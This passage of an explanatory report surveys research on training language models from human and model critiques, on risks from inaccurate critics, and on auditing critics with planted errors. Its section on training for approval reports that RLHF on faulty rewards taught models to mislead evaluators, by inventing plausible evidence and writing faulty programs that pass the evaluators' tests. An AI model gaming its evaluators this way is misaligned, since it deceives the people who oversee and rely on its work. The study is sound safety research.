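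But InstructGPT wrote the refinements as well as the critiques, so the comparison changes both the critic and the refiner. The change of refiner could matter even when the refinements are correct. The reference solutions are all correct, yet a model trained on them did slightly worse on its first attempt than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues suspect that these solutions are harder to learn from because they contain more code that CodeGen-Mono would rarely write itself. InstructGPT's refinements might have the same problem, whereas the human critiques went to a refiner built from CodeGen-Mono, whose programs would look more familiar.

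More model feedback improved results modestly, but they stayed below those from the human critiques. The team had InstructGPT critique and revise programs for up to 200 exercises, and trained only on revisions that passed the tests.

### When feedback shapes the update itself

In the 2023 process, the model imitates finished answers. Newer methods usually build on reinforcement learning. In a common version called GRPO, the model answers a question several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, the adjustment to answer *i* is proportional to

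$$A_i=r_i-\bar r,$$

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward and *r̄* is the average reward of the group. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Critiques can help a model solve questions that it fails in every attempt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, found that a model trained with rewards alone still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. When told only that its answers were incorrect, the model solved 7% of these questions. With step-by-step critiques from another model, it solved 55%, even though the team counted only 60% of those critiques as valid.

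#### Critique-GRPO

Zhang and colleagues built Critique-GRPO on this finding. The method generates refinements only when every first answer is wrong. It adds a few of them to the group, choosing correct ones first, and scores them like any other answer. If one right refinement joins seven wrong answers, the average reward is 0.125 and the refinement gets +0.875, its reward minus the average. If the refinement is wrong too, all rewards stay at zero, so the bad critique has no effect on training as long as the checker is right.

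Critique-GRPO also gives extra weight to parts of a refinement that the model was unlikely to write on its own. When the team added the method's features one at a time, adding critiques and one random refinement raised the average score by 0.6 points, and adding this weighting later raised it by 3.1. The weighting helps the model learn from correct but unfamiliar solutions, but it would also help the model learn from unfamiliar wrong solutions that got past the checker.

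In another version of the framework, the critic's own verdict sets the reward. Without a separate check, a critic who mistakenly approves an answer directly rewards the model for it.

#### RL from text feedback

Song and colleagues propose two methods for RL from text feedback (RLTF). One of them, self-distillation, uses the model's revised answers to train its first attempts. It weights each revised answer by its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If six of eight first answers were right and a bad critique leads to a wrong revision, that revision gets a weight of −0.75, so the model learns to avoid it.

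The feedback-modelling method trains the model to predict the critique from the question and the answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. No checker examines the critique, so a model trained on false critiques learns to predict them.

Both methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning when the critic was capable. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 37% accuracy with ordinary reinforcement learning, 80% with self-distillation and 88% with feedback modelling. The gains were much smaller on a standard mathematics test, where the three methods reached 53%, 55% and 57% respectively. The critic had 235 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about critics who know less than the model being trained. Self-distillation did less well when the team replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only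 whether the answer was correct.

#### SDPO

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the revision. In their method, SDPO, the model answers a question, receives feedback, and then rescores its original answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Training moves the model's predictions towards those it makes after seeing the feedback. For the token *y*ₜ, the adjustment is

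$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where *x* is the question, *f* is the feedback, *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer, and π is the model's probability. If the model gives a token a probability of 80% without the feedback and 10% with it, the adjustment is about −2.1, and the token becomes less likely in future.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns lower probability to a few tokens of its answer, and training would make those tokens less likely. But the program was already correct on an ordinary reading of the request. The feedback acts as a new instruction, and the update would be the same if a mistaken critic had written the feedback.

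In their main coding experiments, this danger is small because the feedback comes from running the programs. For example, it might report a division by zero and the input that caused it. A person's written critique has no comparable guarantee of being true. With feedback from running the programs, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 48.8% of a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

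#### MulFeRL

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques more cautiously. The model makes eight attempts at a question. If all of them fail, a critic reads the attempts in pairs and comments on what went wrong, without giving the answer. The critic then merges the comments into one critique, and the model makes eight more attempts with this critique at the start of its reasoning. If those also fail, there is one more round.

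If the checker marks some of the new attempts correct, training favours them over the wrong ones. If it marks all of them correct, training favours them over the earlier failures. If every attempt still fails after two rounds, the model doesn't change. Training also skips the critique's text, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

A poor critique therefore mostly makes an update less likely. If each new attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁸. If a good critique raises *q* to 5% and a bad one leaves it at 1%, the chance of an update from one round is 34% with the good critique and 8% with the bad one.

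The method may also make the model somewhat more resistant to bad critiques. When a critique is wrong, the attempts that succeed tend to be those that ignore it, and training rewards these attempts with the critique still in the model's context. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The four methods with weak and strong critics

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each method and with critics of different strength. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. No model received critiques during these tests. RLTF here means the feedback-modelling method. The model scored 50.34 before training and 61.24 after GRPO without critiques.

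| Method | Critic: Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model | Critic: Qwen3-4B itself, before training | Critic: GPT-4o-mini | Critic: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 57.86 | 60.06 | 60.84 | 61.51 |
| RLTF | 58.42 | 59.74 | 62.36 | 62.78 |
| Critique-GRPO | 58.18 | 61.35 | 62.12 | 63.65 |
| MulFeRL | 61.32 | 65.62 | 66.84 | 68.36 |

With the 1.7-billion-parameter critic, three methods did about three points worse than training without critiques. The models still improved on their starting point, so a developer who compared them only with the untrained model would conclude that the critiques were helping. The fourth method, MulFeRL, did about as well as training without critiques. With GPT-4o, all four methods beat 61.24, although SDPO's lead of 0.27 points is smaller than the usual variation between runs.

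One simple explanation is that SDPO and RLTF let the critique affect the update without confirming that it helped. This explanation fits Critique-GRPO less well, because the checker also scores its refinements. Other differences between the methods could account for some of the gap.

One possible difference is which answers receive critiques. MulFeRL uses the critic only when every attempt at a question has failed, so the critic can misdiagnose an error but can't object to a correct answer. Li and colleagues say that the rival methods generally critique a wider range of answers, in which case a weak critic might object to correct ones. But the published version of Critique-GRPO also limits refinement to questions on which every first answer failed, so such objections can't explain its result unless Li and colleagues ran an earlier version.

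MulFeRL also gives the model up to 16 further attempts guided by critiques, while Critique-GRPO had one in this comparison. The extra attempts require more computation during training. Each critique merges four comments, which may remove some of a weak critic's random mistakes. The MulFeRL team set up all the competing methods and may have tuned its own more carefully.

Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 68.13 when trained with Critique-GRPO using its own critiques, compared with 63.75 with GRPO. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing from its own critiques in the comparison by Li and colleagues. The models and settings differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a critic's value depends on the rest of the process.

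A critic's usefulness also depends on the model being trained. Li and colleagues took the same 1.7-billion-parameter critic that hadn't helped Qwen3-4B and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, an older and weaker model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.58 after GRPO and 43.35 after MulFeRL with the small critic. As the break-even rule also implies, the same critics can become less useful as a model improves, even with a checker to prevent outright harm.

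A critic's size is only a rough guide to its ability. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different critics, the average score was highest, at 47.98, with a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to critique mathematics. The average was 47.08 with GPT-4o and 46.79 with a general model of 405 billion parameters. The differences are small, but the specialist did at least as well as the much larger general models.

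A developer who can afford a strong critic might ask it to write solutions instead. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, spending about as much on its solutions as they had on its critiques. Qwen3-4B reached 66.22 after training on the solutions, 2.1 points less than with MulFeRL but more than with any other critique method. Human experts charge differently for the two kinds of work, so a developer hiring them would have to repeat the comparison with their prices.

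### Wrong verdicts and corrupted diagnoses

The critics in that comparison were all models, and none was told to write false critiques. Li and colleagues also tested deliberately false critiques, but only after training, by giving the trained models one chance to revise their answers. In the wrong-verdict test, they reversed the verdict and had the critic write a critique to match. In another test, they corrupted the diagnosis throughout. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, in per cent, after training by three methods.

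| Feedback before the revision | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; original answer | 61.24 | 63.65 | 68.36 |
| Full critique | 64.76 | 67.05 | 72.05 |
| Correct verdict only | 62.68 | 63.92 | 69.09 |
| Corrupted diagnosis | Not reported | Not reported | 67.04 |
| Wrong verdict | 58.70 | 60.88 | 66.19 |

For the MulFeRL model, a full critique added 3.7 points, a corrupted diagnosis took away 1.3 and a wrong verdict took away 2.2. Wrong verdicts took slightly more away from the other two models. If these effects hold when true and false critiques are mixed, a round of revision would help the MulFeRL model as long as fewer than about 63% of critiques had the wrong verdict. The limit for the Critique-GRPO model would be about 55%.

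Part of MulFeRL's resilience may come from the fixed place it reserves for the critique within the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues trained another version that received critiques as ordinary instructions, and it lost 2.9 points when verdicts were wrong and 2.0 when diagnoses were corrupted. The difference between the two versions is modest, but the fixed place takes little effort to add.

These results show how trained models respond to bad advice, not what happens when a model trains on it. Blatantly corrupted advice may also be easier to resist than a sincere mistake, because a lay critic who misunderstands a proof will usually quote real lines from it and give a coherent reason for objecting.

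### What a critic needs to know

None of these experiments trains one model on critiques written by laypeople and another on critiques of the same answers written by experts. Comparing smaller and larger model critics is an imperfect substitute, because a larger model may have better reasoning as well as more knowledge. An experiment from October 2026 comes closer by changing a critic's knowledge while keeping the critic itself the same.

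Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, trained AI agents to handle multi-step customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. A critic model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed each step the agents took. When it found a mistake, it explained what was wrong and wrote the action the agent should have taken. The team then trained the agents to produce the explanation and the corrected action.

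The critic normally had information that the agent lacked, such as the reference actions, the criteria for success and the simulated customer's hidden circumstances. It also had detailed instructions about common mistakes, such as changing the wrong order or skipping an identity check. Zeng and colleagues removed the private information, shortened the instructions, or did both. The table gives the success rates of three agents after training on the resulting critiques.

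| What the critic had | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information and detailed instructions | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Private information and short instructions | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Short instructions only | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |
| No training | 24.5% | 42.4% | 47.8% |

Removing private information from a critic with detailed instructions lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, while shortening the instructions of a critic with private information lowered it by 2.7 points. Most of the 2.7-point loss came from the weakest agent, Gemma 4 E2B, which lost 6.5 points. Nemotron did equally well with the shorter instructions. Training improved every agent even with the least informed critic, though Gemma 4 E4B gained less than a point.

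The private information was closer to an answer key than to expertise. A human specialist in airline bookings would know the rules but not the reference actions for a particular customer. The result supports giving critics a reference solution or the marking criteria, where these exist, before spending more effort on general instructions. It doesn't show how much a lay critic with an answer key would still miss. Someone who doesn't understand a subject may not recognize that an unfamiliar solution is equivalent to the reference, and may wrongly report an error.

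The informed critic didn't need to be stronger than the agent. When Gemma 4 31B used the private information to critique its own attempts, training raised its success rate from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in a simulated online shop.

In both settings, all four agents did better when trained only on the explanations of their mistakes than when trained only on the corrected actions, by five percentage points on average. Accurate explanations are therefore valuable, but an agent would also learn a false one. A checker that tests only the corrected action would accept a correct action even if its explanation were wrong.

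## Training on critiques when no test can check the answer

Unit tests can reject a bad program, but no comparable test exists for a treatment plan, a contract or a review of research. A database can confirm the usual dose of a drug, but someone has to judge whether the advice suits a particular patient. In such work, the critic's judgement guides the revision, and the same critic, or people much like them, then decide whether the revision succeeded. If they share a mistaken belief, they will ask for the wrong change and then approve it. The developer has no independent grounds for rejecting a revision, so the break-even rule applies in full.

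### How language-feedback training picks a refinement

The early experiments on summaries of Reddit posts had no test to check the answers. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues picked the refinement closest in meaning to the critique, reasoning that critiques often describe what the improved text should look like. For a larger experiment in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired 31 annotators and collected critiques of 5,000 summaries. These critiques varied much more, and picking the most similar refinement now worked no better than picking at random.

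The team turned instead to FeedME, the relative of GPT-3 that had written the refinements. FeedME saw the post, the old summary, the critique and one of five refinements, and had to say whether the new summary incorporated the critique. The refinement's score was

$$R=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})},$$

where *P* is the probability that FeedME gave to each reply. The team averaged the scores over five wordings of the question and kept the refinement with the highest average. All five wordings concern whether the refinement incorporates the critique, and none concerns whether the critique is correct.

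The mathematical justification for the method relies on the same assumption. It starts from a measure of how good a summary is, given the post. The team then substitutes a score that also depends on the critique, arguing that quality is easier to assess with the critique. They also treat the refinements as "all equally good due to the high quality of human feedback". Both steps are reasonable if the critiques are right. For Reddit summaries they mostly will be, since anyone who reads the post can see what the summary left out, but a lay critic of medical advice has no such text to compare it with.

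### Rewarding obedience to a false alarm

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take methotrexate, and the model correctly replies, "Take 15 mg once a week, always on the same day." A lay critic writes, "Arthritis tablets are taken every day. Correct the schedule." This is a dangerous false alarm, because taking the weekly dose every day can kill. The table shows three possible refinements, with invented scores like those FeedME's successor might give.

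| Refinement | Incorporates the critique? | Score | Medical quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 15 mg every day, at the same time." | Yes | 0.95 | Potentially fatal |
| "Take 15 mg regularly, as your doctor advised." | Partly | 0.40 | Too vague to be safe |
| "Take 15 mg once a week. Do not take this medicine daily." | No | 0.05 | Correct, and clearer than before |

The selection rule keeps the first refinement. A refiner that knows about methotrexate may well write the third, but the rule discards it. The developer then trains the model to give the fatal advice whenever a patient asks the question.

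Generating more refinements makes the final choice more likely to follow a mistaken critique. If each of five refinements has an independent 50% chance of following the critique, at least one will do so 97% of the time, and a perfect selector will find it. Crowdworkers judged that the refinements FeedME selected incorporated the critique's main point only 57.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for randomly chosen ones. A more capable selector would choose refinements that follow the critique more often, even when the critique flags an error that isn't there.

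Other ways of choosing a refinement did better without using the critique. Human evaluators preferred FeedME's choice to a random refinement 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest refinement and 63% for the choice of a scoring model trained on people's preferences between summaries. Such a scoring model isn't trained to reward refinements for following the critique. But it learns what raters like, so if raters wrongly believed that arthritis tablets are for daily use, its scores would reflect that error too.

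### What the critiques added

Much of the improvement in the summaries came from revision itself. When FeedME revised a summary without a critique, evaluators preferred the new version to the original 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with a critique and 69.1% with selection among five refinements.

The gain after training was smaller. A GPT-3 model beat summaries written by the annotators 31.3% of the time when trained on 5,000 refinements and 27.3% of the time when trained on FeedME's unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the advantage is plausible but uncertain.

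Who wrote the critiques may have mattered. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on 100 summaries refined using their own critiques, and evaluators preferred its output 57% of the time over that of a model trained on unrevised summaries. When hired annotators wrote the 100 critiques, the two kinds of training tied. The researchers point out that their own critiques often said what the new summary should include, while the annotators could write anything. Other parts of the experiment also changed, including the selection method and the evaluators, so the comparison is only suggestive.

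### Errors that nobody mentions

A missed error can harm training even when the refiner doesn't accept every critique. If no critic mentions the error, the refiner has no particular reason to fix it, and the developer trains on the result as an example of good work.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a serious fault. If critics name the fault in 30% of these (60) and the refiner repairs 60% of those (36), 164 faulty answers remain, even if no false alarm leads the refiner to spoil a good answer. Without a checker, all 164 would go into training, compared with about 33 if a checker let through a fifth of wrong answers.

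Developers can easily underestimate this number. Scheurer and colleagues asked annotators to describe only the most important shortcoming of each summary, then say whether there was another important one. Annotators said there was not in 92% of cases. But an annotator who overlooks an error will also report that nothing is missing, so the figure measures how satisfied annotators were with their critiques. OpenAI's raters also called many answers flawless that other reviewers later marked down.

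Revision can also make a surviving error harder to see. Suppose the original answer had wrongly told the patient, in one blunt sentence, to take methotrexate daily. A lay critic finds the answer curt and asks for clear steps and a more confident tone. The revised answer has numbered steps and a reassuring opening, so it looks like a hospital leaflet to the next reviewer, but it still gives the same fatal dose.

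Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much a confident tone hides factual errors. They had several language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with some instructions calling for a cautious style and others for an assertive one. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked each answer for factual errors and were free to search the web. The researchers then carefully checked 300 answers themselves.

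| Style requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, yet the crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in them. If the two sets of figures are comparable and every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the faulty cautious answers and 9% of the faulty assertive ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks were not fully neutral, because they were checking their own hypothesis. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither point easily explains why the crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the answers that contained more.

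A bad impression can have the opposite effect, leading critics to see factual errors that are not there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, though they had instructions to judge facts independently of the request. A critic who dislikes an answer's style may make the same mistake.

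Having critics look for specific errors before they judge an answer overall may help. Some crowdworkers checked each answer against a list of errors before giving it an overall score, and their scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list. A developer could therefore have critics check an answer's claims before they comment on its prose, though this won't help a critic who cannot tell whether a claim is true.

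### Training for approval

If confident errors escape notice, training a model to win approval can reward them. Hosking and colleagues found that more assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta had trained heavily on human preferences, was more assertive than a Cohere model at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training.

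Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly tested the effect of training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a scoring model to imitate human ratings and then training a language model to earn high scores from it. The team used tasks with known answers so they could tell whether people were being misled, but kept those answers out of the training reward.

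One task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer. The team tried two scoring models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The other task was to write a program. The team rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing two or three simple tests of their own.

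Thirty-five people with experience as teachers, writers, editors or students then judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The table shows how often the judges accepted a wrong answer before and after the model's training.

| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
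| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more answers after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. Most evaluators became worse at judging, though they didn't put in less effort. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem.

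The trained models had become better at what people look for. They argued more consistently, invented evidence that sounded relevant, and picked quotations to fit their arguments. Their faulty programs had fewer obvious mistakes and were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Evaluators easily rejected a program from the untrained model that passed 58.3%.

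Both experiments collected ratings and error marks, not written critiques. The effect of a confident tone probably carries over to written critiques, because a critic has to notice a fault before describing it. A critic who accepts a wrong answer will write an approving critique or comment on something minor, leaving the error uncorrected.

Wen and colleagues' result carries over less directly. Reinforcement learning repeatedly rewards whatever scores well, which gives a model many chances to learn what fools people. Choosing among five refinements gives far fewer chances to exploit critics' blind spots. The problem returns if the developer trains a scoring model or a model critic on the same people's judgements and uses it to supply the reward. Writing a critique might also make people harder to fool, because they have to point to something specific. Wen and colleagues didn't test this,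 because their evaluators judged only whether an answer was right. They also didn't compare evaluators of different ability, and their 7-billion-parameter models were small even at the time.

### When critics mostly discuss form

Shallow critiques can change a model even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose critics read 1,000 legal memos, and 700 critiques ask for shorter paragraphs, headings or a friendlier tone while 300 correct the law. The 700 style revisions all differ from the originals in much the same way, so training reinforces the same change repeatedly. The legal corrections cover different points about contracts, deadlines and jurisdictions, and few of them repeat. The model will probably learn the style long before it learns any particular point of law, and its memos will look better while their legal advice stays much the same.

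*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what trained annotators write about. The annotators compared two answers to the same request and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Words about correctness appeared in 49.4% of the explanations, words about clarity, relevance or formatting in 49.5%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%. For science questions, which went to people with relevant degrees, the figure for correctness rose to 62.4%.

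Under the guidelines, annotators were to put helpfulness and correctness first and use length only to break ties. Nearly a third mentioned length anyway, but this is weak evidence of a preoccupation with form because the word counts are crude. They treat "detailed" and "comprehensive" as words about length, though a writer may use them to praise an answer for covering an essential point. The annotators were also explaining their preferences, not writing critiques for a refiner to act on.

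Explanations mentioned length or detail more often for code (38.0%) than for general requests (31.3%). Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the guidelines for annotating code, which included a question about comments. A developer who wants critiques of substance can therefore start by removing questions about style or giving them to a different critic.

Length can also become a stand-in for quality. In the 2023 summarising experiment, 77% of the critiques concerned what the summary covered and only 16% concerned its accuracy. The longest refinement usually won, which is unsurprising because missing content is a real fault in a summary and FeedME's originals were shorter than the ones people wrote. In technical work, the same preference for length would reward a refiner for adding plausible material that no critic can check.

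### Models that learn to write critiques

Human critiques have improved models on open-ended work, which is the best reply to this pessimism. Wang and colleagues used the *HelpSteer3* critiques to train a model critic, and used people's revisions to train an editor, or refiner. Both started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries contributed, under the same qualifications and agreement rule as the whole collection.

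The team followed several further rules in building the editor's 14,461 training examples. They left out answers that most critics considered perfect, which kept out many potential false alarms about good work. They also left out answers so poor that an editor would have had to start again. Each human editor described the changes made, and a language model compared this description with the critiques. The team then removed from each example any critique that the human editor appeared to have ignored.

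The table shows results on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, many of them technical. A language model scores the answers. The original answers came from another NVIDIA model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B.

| Who critiques and edits | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody; original answers | 85.0 |
| The NVIDIA model itself, for both | 84.6 |
| Trained critic; the NVIDIA model edits | 85.4 |
| No critic; an editor trained without critiques | 84.5 |
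| Trained critic and trained editor | 87.0 |

The differences in the table are small relative to the uncertainty in each score, which is about 1.5 points. But with Llama 3.3's own answers, the trained pair raised the score from 62.4 to 74.8, far too large a gain to be due to chance. Critiques helped most with hard requests. On an easier set, the editor trained without critiques did better than the one that used them.

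Repetition produced larger gains. The score reached 91.0 with eight first answers per request and 16 useful critiques of each. Picking the best of 16 answers without critiques took a similar amount of computation and scored 88.5. When a better model picked the final answer, the critique system scored 92.7, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at the time.

Wang and colleagues also trained the NVIDIA model to produce the improved answers directly, and its score rose from 85.0 to 88.4. A scoring model had chosen among those answers, but no checker had tested them. The experiment covered nearly the whole process at issue here, from human critiques to a better model.

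Human annotators also preferred the critique system, though less strongly. In-house annotators compared answers to 44 general requests and chose the critique system's answer 16 times and the original's 7 times, with 21 ties. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The annotators mentioned better factual accuracy, coherence and conciseness, so the critics had evidently not just taught the model to pad its answers. But no specialist checked whether the answers were correct, and none of the 44 requests came from the science or coding sets. The result is good evidence that carefully managed human critiques can help, but weaker evidence about critiques from people who don't understand the work.

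#### What the trained critic copied

A model critic learns to imitate the critiques that people wrote. If a fifth of human critiques of a certain kind of faulty answer mention the fault, a perfect imitator will mention it a fifth of the time. If the imitator wrote ten independent critiques, there would be an 89% chance that at least one mentioned the fault, which may be one reason why generating more critiques helped. But if no human critic mentioned that kind of fault, the imitator has no example to copy. The agreement rule can cause this by removing a lone specialist's critiques before training. Llama has some medical and legal knowledge of its own and might still notice the fault, but training on approving critiques of such answers would teach it not to mention the fault.

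Some of the copied habits were good. When the NVIDIA model critiqued its own work, it wrote four to five times as much as the trained critic and often asked for more detail. Its revised answers were longer than the trained pair's (an average of 3,587 characters versus 2,614) and scored lower on Arena Hard.

The trained critic also often described an answer without suggesting any improvement, and only about two in three of its comments gave the editor something to change. This may be because the human critics had been asked to justify a grade. Wang and colleagues worked around the problem by generating extra critiques and favouring those with the most words such as "however", "lack" and "improve". This method selects critiques that raise objections, but mistaken objections contain those words as often as valid ones do.

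The editor also learned to follow critiques more consistently. After its first round of training, it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critiques pointed to clear improvements. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward edits that followed the critiques over both unchanged copies and edits that followed the human editor's own opinion, and the editor stopped returning answers unchanged. This training gives an editor little incentive to leave a correct answer alone when a critic wrongly objects to it.

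Wang and colleagues sided with the critics because, when they inspected cases in which a human editor had disagreed with a critique, they found the critic right much more often, though they give no count. They suspect that editors avoided admitting to faults that would take a lot of work to fix, while critics had nothing to lose by mentioning them. If the critics were lay people and the editor a specialist, siding with the critics would train the model to prefer the lay opinion.

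## Auditing critics with planted errors and expert re-review

Siding with the critics makes sense only if they are usually right. The break-even rule also requires knowing how many real faults critics find and how often they object to sound work. An audit can measure all of this in two stages. In the first, a specialist plants known errors in answers to see which ones critics miss. In the second, an expert re-review, specialists check what critics wrote about ordinary answers to see how often their claims are true.

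Both stages need separate results for each field, because the same critic can do well in one and poorly in another. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then had AI systems review the papers. Three of the systems found 18 to 27% of the misrepresented citations in the astrophysics papers, but 58 to 60% of those in the machine-learning papers. The team suspects that the underlying models know the machine-learning literature better.

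### How to plant an error

1. A specialist takes an answer that other specialists consider sound and inserts one realistic fault.
2. The specialist records what is wrong, why it matters and how hard it should be to find.
3. A second specialist confirms the fault, and a few other people try to find it, to make sure it isn't obvious.
4. The developer mixes the faulty answers with sound ones and hides both among the critics' ordinary work.
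5. Two scorers, who don't know who wrote each critique, independently decide whether it names the recorded fault.

The difficulty of planted errors needs a definition. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error was a small mismatch between the same number in the abstract and the text, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. These grades can be compared only within one type of error, since a subtle misquotation may be much harder to find than a subtle arithmetic error.

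Obvious planted errors make critics look better than they are. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, replacing an earlier set that AI models found too easily. The harder set included deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. Eleven AI systems together found 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. An audit of human critics should also include omissions, because noticing one requires knowing what ought to be there.

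The critics being audited shouldn't be the people who test how hard the planted errors are to find. If a developer keeps only the errors that those critics missed in a trial, their measured recall will be low however good they are. It is also worth checking that the editing leaves no traces that give the errors away. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, and the small models did poorly, which suggests that the planted bugs had no simple giveaway.

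Measuring false alarms requires sound answers, as it does in a qualifying test for new critics. Litvak's experiment included none, and the AI systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review an unaltered copy of every paper. Since a published paper may have real faults, they checked the complaints about these copies before counting any as false alarms. A developer should check complaints about supposedly sound answers in the same way.

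Scorers should credit a critique only if it identifies the recorded fault. For the file-opening program that confuses `/safedir` with `/safedir2`, a critic might write, "The path check looks fragile and needs more tests." The comment concerns the right line but doesn't say what is wrong with it. *ProReviewer* (2026) used a language model to score reviews of papers with planted logical errors. When people checked a sample of the model's decisions, 88% of the credited detections were genuine. The rest came from comments that mentioned the altered claim without identifying the error.

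The specialist's description of a planted error probably makes scoring more consistent. When McAleese and colleagues asked contractors which of two critiques was better, the contractors often disagreed, but they agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug. The programs in the two comparisons also differed, so the description may not account for the whole improvement. It plausibly helps because judges mainly have to compare two pieces of text, rather than find the program's faults alone and decide how much each one matters. But a mistaken description will mislead every judge in the same way, so a second specialist should confirm it.

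Critics may catch planted errors at a different rate than the model's own mistakes. OpenAI's planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder to find, but the natural ones were in the sample only because a rater had already noticed them. A planted error is usually one change to an otherwise sound answer, but a model that misunderstands a question may build its whole answer on the misunderstanding, leaving no inconsistency for a critic to notice.

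The mix of errors may be unrealistic too. Litvak sampled errors evenly across categories, although nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. He considered estimating the frequencies from critics' catch rates. If critics catch only 10% of one kind of error, the true number should be about ten times what they report. But this method fails for errors that nobody catches, because there are no reports to scale up. A developer can make planted errors more realistic by copying faults that specialists have found in the same model's answers, but the audit then won't test for any kind of fault the specialists have overlooked.

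### What journal reviewers missed

Medical journals tested their reviewers this way long before AI developers did. The *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent reviewers a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, and the *BMJ* altered a paper it was about to publish. In a larger experiment, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three altered papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review.

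| Experiment | Reviews | Errors planted in each paper | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 32% of major errors, 25% of minor ones |
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 221 | 8 | A median of 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor | Averages of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors |

The reviewers therefore failed to report about two-thirds or more of the major errors. In the *BMJ*'s 1998 experiment, no reviewer reported more than five of the eight errors, and 16% reported none. Schroter and colleagues also gave some reviewers a short course or a self-teaching package, which only slightly affected how many errors they found.

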